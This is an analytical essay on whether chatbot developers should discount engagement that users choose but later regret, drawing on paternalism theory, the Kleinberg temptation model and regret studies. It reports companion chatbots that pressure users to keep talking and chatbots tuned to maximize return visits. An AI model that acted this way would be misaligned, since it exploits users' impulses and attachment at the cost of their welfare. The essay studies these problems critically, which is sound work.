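# Paternalism and user autonomy when chatbot developers discount use that people choose but later regret

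## What it means to discount use that someone has chosen

Chatbot developers can see how long and how often people use their products, but usually not whether people are glad of it afterwards. Two people might each talk to the same chatbot from 11:30 p.m. to 1 a.m. every night. One is glad of the time and would not give it up, while the other gets up tired and wishes he had slept. Their logs are identical, with the same start times, number of messages and nightly returns. The question is what the developer may do about a difference that its data doesn't show.

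Ninety minutes is close to the average reported for Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, put users' average at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*.

A developer could rely on the logs alone and treat both users as equally well served. It could also count some of this use for less because the people who chose it later regret it. Someone would then have to judge which use people regret, and the developer would be setting aside what its users did in favour of what it believes they would say about it. The right choice may also depend on whether the user is an ordinary adult, a lonely person who has come to rely on the chatbot, or a child.

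### How time spent becomes a target

Engagement is how much and how often someone uses a chatbot. Developers measure it by session length, messages, return visits or retention, which is the share of users still coming back after a set number of days. A developer may at first only record these figures, but they can end up shaping the product through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. If a developer includes engagement in the rating, training favors replies that increase it.

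Developers can take the rating directly from usage logs. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers did this at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it, and as unengaging if it came just before the user left. They trained a second model to predict that label, had the chatbot draft several replies at each turn, and sent the user the draft with the best predicted score. The most successful version also marked down replies that users had asked the chatbot to redo. After thirty days, it had raised retention by about 30% compared with the same chatbot without the scoring model.

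*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system at Meta, for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and those rankings supplied the main reward. Another model predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and Meta used its predictions to help choose training examples. Meta then ran week-long A/B tests, in which a developer gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares what they do. The two main measures were "breadth", the average share of the test period's days or other time units in which a user was active, and "depth", the average amount of engagement among people who used the characters at all. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after launch improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4%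 in depth. Neither measure includes what users thought of their week, so the two people in the example would add the same amount to each.

Developers can optimize a product for return visits even when its purpose is quite different. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe rewriting the standing instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, over eight rounds of testing. In each round they rejected candidates that did worse on checks for safety and flattery, then kept whichever of the rest brought the most people back the next day, or the old instructions if none did better. Next-day return rose by 13.2%, after a correction for the way luck inflates results when the winner is always picked.

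### Chosen, regretted and endorsed use

These methods assume what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 as a way to infer consumers' preferences from their purchases. Applied to chatbots, it implies that someone who stays for 90 minutes wanted to stay that long, and that the two users want the same thing because they behave the same way. Irvine and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they assume that users who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and be more likely to return.

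Regretted use is use that the user chose and later wishes had not happened or had been shorter. Regret may cover only part of a session. A tired user, for example, may be content with his first half hour but wish he had stopped at midnight. Endorsed use is use that the user still approves of after thinking about it. Much use is presumably neither, since people rarely think back over an ordinary evening.

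Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, contains a similar idea. It treats reliance on the chatbot as acceptable when it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The word "would" makes this broader than endorsed use as defined here, which requires that the person has thought about the use and approved of it. It also covers use that the person is only predicted to approve of, and someone other than the user may be making that prediction.

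Discounting means giving some engagement less weight, or none, when a developer trains, tests or designs a chatbot. Suppose two users each chat for 90 minutes one night, 60 of them after midnight, and one is glad of it while the other regrets it. A developer that adds up minutes would score the night at 180. If it knew which user regretted the time, it could give his minutes half weight, for a total of 135. Because it does not know, it might instead halve every minute after midnight. Each user would then count for 60 minutes, for a total of 120, and the glad user's time would be discounted as much as the other's. Developers can try to tell such users apart, for instance by asking them, but any method will misclassify some of them.

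The change in the score affects the two users only if it leads the developer to alter the chatbot, for example by training it to stop ending every reply with a question that invites another message.

OpenAI has publicly committed to something like discounting. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company's commentary on the rules for its models, describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That phrase implies that only some time on the site is beneficial. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced plans to test advertisements, contains an unqualified promise: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

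OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does pay attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that they found the product useful. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) found that the rate of return had become an important measure inside the company by April 2025. That October, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A developer can therefore give session length no weight and still be unable to distinguish the two users, because both come back every night.

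### When discounting is paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it meets three conditions. It interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, it is done without that person's consent, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

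A chatbot that shuts everyone out at midnight so that they will sleep meets all three conditions. If a user had asked for the midnight limit himself, he would have consented to it, and it would be precommitment, a limit that a person sets in advance on their own later choices. If the company closed the chatbot at midnight because computing power is expensive, it would be interfering with people for the company's benefit.

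Discounting in training is harder to classify as paternalism, mainly because it is unclear whether it interferes with anyone. Dworkin gives the case of a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to another child with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and it is unclear whether the father has interfered with anything. Users likewise have no obvious claim to a chatbot tuned to keep them talking, so a developer that stops rewarding long late-night sessions may not have interfered with anyone. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* is somewhat wider. It includes interference with a person's decision-making and covers acts that are merely indifferent to what the person values or prefers. A quiet change intended to make people leave sooner fits this definition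 more easily.

Dworkin's consent condition is simpler. It requires only that consent be missing, and Dworkin notes that a person may be unaware of what someone is doing to them. Most users don't know what their chatbot's developer rewards in training, so they have neither agreed to nor refused a change in it.

An act can also fall outside the definition because of its motive. OpenAI argues that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing, which would give the company a commercial reason to care about regret as well as a benevolent one. Dworkin asks whether "only" in his condition is too strong for cases of mixed motives like this one.

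Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists interfere only when a choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, asks whether the person chose the action "in a substantially voluntary way". In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he does not speak the language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist may stop him anyway, because hard paternalists interfere even with informed and voluntary choices.

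In the soft version, a user might tell a chatbot that it must be about midnight when it is nearly two. The chatbot pauses, gives the time and asks whether she wants to go on. If she does, the conversation continues. In the hard version, the chatbot closes for the night and stays closed even when the user says that she knows the time, has thought about it and wants to continue.

OpenAI's break reminder is milder than either. During long sessions, ChatGPT shows a message asking whether this is a good time for a break, with a button marked "Keep chatting". Users can dismiss it with one tap, so some would say it doesn't interfere with anyone.

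The glad user knows what time it is and wants to be there, so only a hard paternalist would stop her. The tired user's case is less clear because, although he also knew the time, he may have found it difficult to stop. People disagree about whether that makes a choice less than voluntary, and how much soft paternalism permits in practice depends a good deal on the answer.

### Harm, regret and the right to act

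People arguing about chatbot use often confuse three separate questions: whether the use was bad for the user, whether the user regrets it, and whether anyone else may act on that.

Whether the use was bad for someone depends on how it affected their sleep, mood, work and friendships, and the user can be wrong about that. Suppose the glad user's nightly conversations are hurting her work and gradually putting her job at risk, but she blames her poor results on a difficult manager. The use is bad for her, but she does not regret it. People can also regret use that did them no harm. Someone might spend an evening rehearsing a difficult conversation with his sister, and still feel embarrassed that he practised on a machine even though the conversation went well.

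The two also require different evidence. Zhu and colleagues defend their use of next-day return partly by noting that people who used Ash more also improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression. This correlation is relevant to whether use is good for people on average, though people who were already getting better may also have been more likely to stay. Slingshot AI can't use it to identify which users regret the previous night's use, because that requires asking them or finding some other sign of regret.

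Knowing whether use harms someone and whether he regrets it doesn't settle who may intervene. Suppose everyone, including the tired user, agrees that the late nights harm him and that he regrets them. A friend may tell him to go to bed, and he may set himself a limit. Whether the company that runs the chatbot may decide for him is a further question. Measuring his sleep or his regret can't answer it, because it concerns authority over his evenings. Intervening can also be permissible without harm or regret, for example if the glad user asks the chatbot to stop at one o'clock.

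According to Dworkin, Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind for that adult's own good, but in the case of a child he put it on those who object to the interference.

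## Why time spent does not show what a user wants

A company that wants its users to be happy can still make them worse off if it assumes they want more of whatever they use most. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how this happens, introduced with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, since the guest seems to love chips. But the guest may be hoping someone will move the bowl out of reach, even while he takes another handful.

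Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of their model. The company in it cares only about its users' welfare but can see only what they do. The researchers had in mind feeds of posts and videos, which people go through one item after another. In a chatbot, an item would be one user message and the chatbot's reply.

### Two ways of deciding to stay

The model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of the user. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app.

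System 1 reacts first. With probability *p*, the item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. If the item does not appeal to system 1, system 2 decides whether to leave.

System 2 values each item at *v* on average until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability *q* that system 2 will still gain from the next one. Otherwise, any further items are worth nothing to it. Staying also takes time that the user could spend on something else, such as sleep, and *W* is the value of that alternative. An item that system 2 still wants therefore brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and an item that it no longer wants brings a loss of *W*.

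On average it takes 1/(1 − *q*) items for system 2 to have had enough. The user then leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to system 1. If *p* is 0.5, there is a one-in-two chance of at least one unwanted item, a one-in-four chance of at least two, a one-in-eight chance of at least three and so on, which adds up to an average of one. The general formula for this average is *p*/(1 − *p*). For a user who visits at all, this gives:

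Average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Wanted and unwanted items both make a session longer, but the unwanted ones make it worse for the user, and the company sees only the total length.

### A longer session can be better or worse

Suppose a chatbot exchange is worth 1.5 to the tired user while he still wants it, and sleeping for the same few minutes is worth 1. If *q* is 0.9, he wants 10 exchanges on average and gains 0.5 more from each than from sleep, for a total gain of 5. If *p* is 0.5, one unwanted exchange follows and he loses 1, so he gains 4 overall.

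The developer now makes the chatbot harder to leave, which raises *p* to 0.9. The user still wants only 10 exchanges, but 9 unwanted ones follow. His session grows from 11 exchanges to 19, and its net value drops from +4 to −4.

Alternatively, the developer could leave *p* at 0.5 and make the chatbot useful for longer, raising *q* to 0.95. The user then wants 20 exchanges, gains 10 from them and loses 1 afterwards. At 21 exchanges, this session is also much longer than the original, but it is worth +9.

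| *p* | *q* | Wanted exchanges | Unwanted exchanges | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 21 | +9 |

An A/B test that measured session length would favour both changes, and Meta's measure of depth would go up in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even an independent group trying to help users, for instance with a browser plug-in that reordered their feeds, would face the same problem if it had only data on users' behaviour.

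Engagement is sometimes a good guide, though. If *p* is zero and a developer improves its chatbot in ways that raise both *q* and *v*, users stay longer because they get more out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. But making a chatbot funnier, for example, might make it both harder to leave and more worthwhile, in which case longer sessions would be good for users up to a point and bad for them beyond it.

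Sessions can also become longer and less valuable when impulse plays no part. Suppose that *p* is zero and a chatbot starts taking 20 exchanges to do what once took 10, with each exchange worth 1.2 instead of 1.5. The user still wants every exchange, because he has not yet got what he came for. But the value of his session falls from 5 to 4 while its length doubles. Kleinberg and colleagues give the equivalent example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

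The developer also does not know what people would otherwise be doing. In the 19-exchange session, the tired user was giving up sleep worth 1 per exchange. If he had instead been giving up a dull television programme worth 0.5 per exchange, the same session would have been worth +5.5 instead of −4. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) compare someone who would otherwise be scrolling through bad news with a student who is putting off studying for an important exam. They argue that a platform should try to keep the first person with content that is both appealing and worthwhile, and should help the student to leave.

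The model simplifies both people and chatbots a good deal. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the mix of items stays the same throughout a session, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just said. They also leave out users who choose things partly to steer an algorithm, a case Shirali has modelled. A chatbot user also has to write something to continue, which takes more thought than letting the next video play. In an extension of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts system 1, although previews can reactivate it. Writing a message might likewise give a user a moment to reconsider, and a reply that ends with a tempting question might work like a preview. So *p* could be lower for chatbots than for video feeds, and it probably varies a lot between chatbots.

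### Why a heavy user may quit abruptly

The user decides whether to open the app using System 2, and he opens it only if he expects the visit to be worthwhile. If he knew that his next session would be worth −4, he would stay away, so the 19-exchange session in the example happens only if he underestimates how hard it will be to stop.

Suppose instead that he predicts this correctly. With *q* at 0.9, he gains 5 from the exchanges that he wants, so he breaks even when he expects 5 unwanted ones to follow, which happens at a *p* of 5/6, or about 0.83. As the developer raises *p* from zero to that point, his average session grows from 10 exchanges to 15, while its value to him falls from 5 to zero. If *p* goes any higher, he stops using the chatbot, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when a company can change only how moreish its content is, engagement is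 highest at the point where the user gets no net value.

The developer's usage figures for this user would therefore peak just before he left. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

They suggest several ways for a company to notice the problem earlier. It can track how many people use the product as well as how long they stay, since longer sessions among fewer users are a bad sign. It can also add breaks, which give system 2 a chance to take over. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they were probably continuing on impulse. By that reasoning, OpenAI could count how many people close ChatGPT when its break reminder appears to help detect impulsive use, which it cannot do from session length alone.

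A company can also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with the time they do spend. In the example, the user wants 10 exchanges but has 11 when *p* is 0.5 and 19 when *p* is 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues call the excess regretful use and warn against simply minimising it. Someone who never opens the app has no regretful use but misses the 10 exchanges he would have valued.

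### Whether the reflective self is the real one

The worked example counts every exchange after the tenth as a pure loss, which assumes an answer to which of the user's preferences matter. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the user could simply have two inconsistent sets of preferences. They choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones and system 1 as getting in the way.

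That choice affects the result. Suppose that the tired user got some pleasure, worth 0.5 each, from the 9 exchanges that he continued on impulse. If that pleasure counts, each of them has a net value of −0.5 instead of −1, and his session is worth +0.5 instead of −4. Perhaps it should count, because people can be too strict with themselves on reflection. Someone who grew up believing that idle chat is a waste of time might disapprove of an evening that did him only good. Some economists reject the idea of a "true self" altogether.

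Anwar and colleagues try to avoid having to say which part of a person is the real one. They give each item two separate values, "enrichment" and "temptation", and assume that people choose according to a weighted mixture of the two. Enrichment is whatever the user genuinely wants to optimise, which might be a stated preference, a long-term benefit or something else. But a developer using their method would still have to decide what counts as enrichment, and could easily make the same assumption as Kleinberg and colleagues.

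So the model cannot show that the last 9 exchanges were bad for the user. It is a better argument against relying on session length. Even if impulsive pleasure counts in full, time spent reliably measures value only if an exchange continued on impulse is worth as much to the user as one he wanted on reflection, and if he always gives up something equally good to have it. Few people would say that either condition holds for their own evenings.

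### Whether return visits are a better sign

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, who worked at Meta, find it unrealistic that users in the Kleinberg model either keep coming back or stay away completely. In practice, people may return more or less often depending on how satisfied they are, so the researchers propose measuring value by how often people return.

In their model, every session makes another visit more likely for a while. The effect of impulsive enjoyment wears off quickly, while that of real usefulness lasts longer. They prove that under certain conditions an analyst can separate the two from a record of someone's visits. For example, a person who returns several times in one evening and then loses interest would look different from one who keeps coming back for months. OpenAI relies on a simpler version of this idea when it treats return visits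 as a sign of usefulness.

The method assumes that impulsive enjoyment wears off faster, and Agarwal and colleagues tested it only on simulated users. They also say it does not cover long-term addictive behaviour, where a person's visits may no longer depend on how good the earlier ones were. This is a serious gap for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

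Data from real platforms can be interpreted in more than one way. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people on a content platform came back sooner after longer sessions. The median time to the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The researchers see this as a good sign because they treat it as a step towards lasting retention. It would be a good sign if people stayed and returned because the content was valuable, but people who find a product hard to resist might also stay longer and return sooner. The keenest users probably do both whatever the platform shows them.

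There is some evidence that frequent chatbot use can accompany dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter agreed that they were dependent on them. Self-reported dependence correlated with how often people used chatbots (0.53) and with an increase in their use over time (0.35). This does not mean that they regretted their use. Many people depend on tools they are glad to have, and these participants also tended to say that they used chatbots to make their lives easier and improve their abilities. But a developer that saw only how often they visited could not tell whether they did so because the chatbot was useful, because they depended on it, or both.

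People sometimes leave because a chatbot has helped them. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, describes a participant who used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to make sense of social interactions and then no longer needed it. A retention metric would count this as a failure. Another participant created a character to help with a new job in healthcare and gradually came to think of her as a friend. The same metric would count that user's continued visits as a success, and they may well have been one.

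People can also keep talking out of a sense of duty. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe AI companions that often expressed needs and made users feel responsible for meeting them. One woman would say good morning to her companion and tell him she loved him, and he would ask repeatedly whether she meant it or was only there because he fulfilled some need of hers. She kept reassuring him. Her messages would count as engagement, but she may have stayed deliberately for his sake and not for her own enjoyment or benefit, a motive that does not fit either half of the Kleinberg model well.

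### When people want more and like it less

Kleinberg and colleagues also treat users as unchanging, although they note that habits may play a large part in overuse. Psychologists who study motivation describe one way people can change by distinguishing liking, the pleasure that an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something that they enjoy less and less, as happens in severe form in some drug and gambling addictions.

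Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether it also happens with chatbots. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, but the researchers adjusted how relationship-seeking its behaviour was. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The five settings ranged from formal and distant to personal and emotionally expressive. The researchers randomly assigned the setting, the topic (personal matters or UK politics) and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations.

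After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on a scale from 0 (boring) to 100 (engaging). This rating measured how much they liked the chatbot, not how long they used it. The researchers set the length of the conversations and paid people to take part, so the trial does not show who would have chosen to talk for longer. The fixed schedule is still useful because it gave everyone roughly the same pattern of use, so a usage log would not have shown any differences in how they felt about it.

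In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people gradually found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They found the two about equally helpful throughout. A developer that relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking versions a month later.

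Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. These ratings were about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. They also rose over the month in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and rose faster when the chatbot was warmer. People who had talked to the warmer versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

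Kirk and colleagues found no matching improvement in mental health. Standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection showed no discernible difference between people who had talked to the warmer and colder versions. The estimates were precise enough that an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. A smaller benefit, or one that takes more than a month to appear, remains possible.

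The researchers also looked at how each person's ratings changed. For 45.2% of participants, liking and wanting both rose, and for 18.1% both fell. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimate that one more person followed this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This implies that about a fifth of people with relationship-avoiding versions also followed the pattern, so relationship-seeking behavior explains only a small part of it.

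These groups are fairly rough. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a slight loss of enjoyment counts the same as a steep one. Sadness at the end of the week is also an indirect measure of wanting. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and some may have been sorry that a pleasant paid study was ending. But that would not explain why sadness rose more steeply with the warmer versions, since the study was ending for everyone.

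### The comparison with friendship

People in good friendships and marriages also lose some of their initial excitement as they grow more attached. A man married for twenty years may find dinner with his wife less thrilling than their first one, but he would miss her far more if she left. This does not show that the marriage was bad for him.

Kirk and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that in a healthy relationship, attachment grows because the relationship is maturing and bringing real benefits. They looked for signs of this in people's ratings of how connected they felt to the chatbot and how well they felt it understood them. These ratings fell over the month in every group, by 1.7 points a week on average, and fell faster with the warmer versions. The researchers take this, along with the lack of any improvement in mental health, as a sign that people were becoming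 more attached without getting what a friendship normally provides.

The reply is somewhat persuasive but not conclusive. Averaged over the month, people still felt about 10 points better understood by the relationship-seeking versions than by the relationship-avoiding ones, so the warmer chatbots offered something people noticed. Feelings of being understood also declined with the colder versions, and some of that decline may have been boredom with a daily task whose topics came from a fixed menu. Four weeks of short conversations is also little time for a friendship. Someone who chatted with a new colleague for ten minutes a day might not become measurably less lonely in the first month, but they could still be right to value the company.

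Kirk and colleagues do not report any outcomes about regret. At the end, 93.2% of participants agreed they had enjoyed the study, but people can enjoy something and still wish they had spent the time differently. Even participants who liked the chatbot more each week may have thought afterwards that they should have called a friend, while some who wanted it more and liked it less may have been glad of every conversation.

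## Whether later regret is the right test

Usage data can't show whether people are glad they used a chatbot, so a developer could ask them. But their answers may depend on when the developer asks.

Suppose a woman quarrels with her brother about their mother's care and talks it over with a chatbot until half past midnight. At the time, she wants to continue. An hour later, lying awake with an early start ahead of her, she wishes she had stopped at eleven. A month later, she is glad of the whole conversation because it gave her the courage to break off contact with her brother, who she believes left all the care to her. But he had been paying their mother's carer all along, and the chatbot had just agreed with her version of events. If she knew this, she would wish the conversation had never happened.

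Revealed preference already relies on the user's judgment during the chat. An hour later, she still remembers what she had meant to do with her evening, but she feels the lost sleep and has not yet seen any benefit. After a month, she can consider the consequences but remembers the evening less well. The delay may also change what people regret. The psychologists Gilovich and Medvec found that people regret things they did more in the short term, while regret about things they failed to do grows over the years. A survey that night might therefore pick up regret about staying up late, and a survey a year later might pick up regret about friends the user never called.

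It is also not obvious why someone should defer now to what they will want later. On a subjectivist view, people's reasons depend on their desires, and at midnight the tired user may not care much how he will feel in the morning. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought subjectivism could not explain why future reasons matter now, and he considered this a serious weakness. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right and that future reasons only sometimes have authority over present choices.

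The woman makes the first three judgments herself, but she never makes the fourth, the informed one. Parfit (2001) distinguishes what people have most reason to want, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to want, which depends on their beliefs. It is rational for the woman to be glad, given what she believes, but the facts give her good reason to wish she had gone to bed. Informed reflection seems the best of the four tests in principle, but no survey can measure it directly, so someone else has to predict what she would think.

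People's judgments of their past use can also change because the product does. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who relied on one companion chatbot for more than a year, during a time of isolation and stress, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it. Then an update made the chatbot more distant. The user felt rejected and manipulated, went through something like grief, and stopped using it. They might well have judged the same year of conversations differently in a survey the week before the update than in one the week after. Their grief isn't clear evidence of regret, since people who mourn a loss often don't regret having had what they lost.

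### The gap between intended and actual use

There is better evidence about regret within the first hour, but it comes from social media. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, for a week. Software on their phones recorded when they opened and closed apps, and a notification invited them to fill in a short survey when they left one of 12 monitored apps. They rated their regret from 1 to 7 and compared the time they had spent with the time they had intended to spend, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). The researchers excluded answers that came more than an hour late and some other data, leaving 1,445 sessions.

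Ahmed and colleagues compared three statistical models to find out whether people regret sessions for being long or for running longer than intended. Each model accounted for some participants being more prone to regret than others. The first predicted regret from the length of the session, the second from the gap between intended and actual use, and the third from both. The last column of the table shows how well each model predicts regret for sessions not used to fit it, with numbers closer to zero being better.

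| Model | Coefficient for length | Coefficient for gap | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.36 | – | −2,662 |
| Gap only | – | 0.76 | −2,515 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.72 | −2,508 |

When the model includes both session length and the gap between intended and actual length, the coefficient for length halves while the one for the gap hardly changes. Length adds little to the predictions once the gap is known. People therefore seem to regret long sessions largely because they had meant to have shorter ones. This supports the suggestion by Kleinberg and colleagues that companies compare the time people want to spend with the time they do spend.

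The gap is still only a rough guide to regret. The correlation between them was 0.48, so the gap accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in regret. Participants also reported their intentions afterwards, in the same survey as their regret, and someone annoyed about a wasted half hour may remember having planned only a quick look. A better study would ask people what they intend before they start. Experts interviewed for *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (Schulz and Speck, 2026) similarly thought that reflective use of AI begins with deciding what one wants from it.

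About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person and about 20% was between people, so a developer can't simply sort its users into those who regret their use and those who don't. Participants also regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. more than daytime sessions of the same length, but only by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. If chatbots are similar, a rule that discounts every minute after midnight would discount a good deal of use that people don't particularly regret.

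The researchers used phone and smartwatch data to predict, before a session began, whether the person would regret it more than usual. When their model compared a session that was regretted more than usual with one that was not, it ranked the first as more likely to be regretted about 74% of the time if it had been trained on other sessions from the same person, but only about 56% of the time for people whose data it had not been trained on. Guessing would give 50%.

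### What may not carry over to chatbots

The social media sessions had a median length of 1.4 minutes, and many probably began with someone picking up a phone out of habit. Chatbot users may have less definite intentions about time because they often can't tell in advance how long a conversation will be worth having. Someone might ask a chatbot for a soup recipe, mention that it was her grandmother's favourite, and spend an hour talking about her grandmother. The gap between the time she intended to spend and the time she spent would be very large, but she might not regret any of it.

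Chatting also differs from scrolling. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Cho and colleagues, in which people rarely regretted messaging and posting but often regretted feeds and recommendations. Talking to a chatbot looks more like messaging, so people might regret it less. But a friend eventually stops replying, whereas a chatbot can keep replying all night, much as a feed keeps supplying new videos. The social media data don't establish which similarity matters more, and a one-week study of 21 young volunteers can't show how older or lonelier people feel about either kind of use.

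People who use a chatbot may also regret what they said or did, rather than how long they spent on it. A five-minute conversation could end with the user sending a message to an ex-partner that he later wishes he hadn't sent.

### Regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this second kind of regret in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma, who led the study, and McCain both worked at Anthropic. They studied what they call disempowerment and didn't measure whether people spent too long chatting. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. They chose these three because a failure in any of them can lead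 people to do things they later regret. The woman who quarrelled with her brother would count because of her false belief about him. Deferring to a chatbot, or losing a skill by relying on it, wouldn't count on its own.

A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. Claude models rated each conversation, and in a test set more than 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorting beliefs, and severe potential for the other two effects was rarer. The risk was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had at least moderate potential for one of the three effects.

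The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. In the typical case of distorted action, a user sent a partner, ex-partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say something like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs, for example that the police were secretly watching them, mostly kept believing them and expressed no regret.

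When judging whether an action was distorted, Sharma and colleagues count regret only if it is connected to the AI's influence. If someone thinks hard about a frank letter, has Claude correct the spelling and later regrets sending it because it went badly, Claude did not distort their action. Claude may have distorted it if they ignored their own doubts and sent what Claude told them to send.

A developer could apply a similar rule to time spent, counting regret only when the chatbot's behaviour contributed to it. Suppose a traveller chats for three hours because her flight is delayed, and later wishes she had read a novel. Her regret has little to do with how the chatbot behaved. A tired user's regret might have a lot to do with it if the chatbot ended every reply with a tempting question. The rule is useful for deciding what the developer is responsible for and should change, but less useful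 for deciding whether the time was well spent, because the traveller wishes she had spent those hours differently whatever the cause.

A separate analysis covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had been distorted. That result is partly circular, because regret was often one of those signs.

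These ratings suggest that approval at the time is a poor indicator of this kind of harm. They don't show that people prefer to be misled, because each rating covers a whole conversation and the study could not show how the same person would have rated more careful replies. The study probably underestimates regret, since it could detect it only when the user expressed it in the same conversation, and most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

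### The case for reflective endorsement

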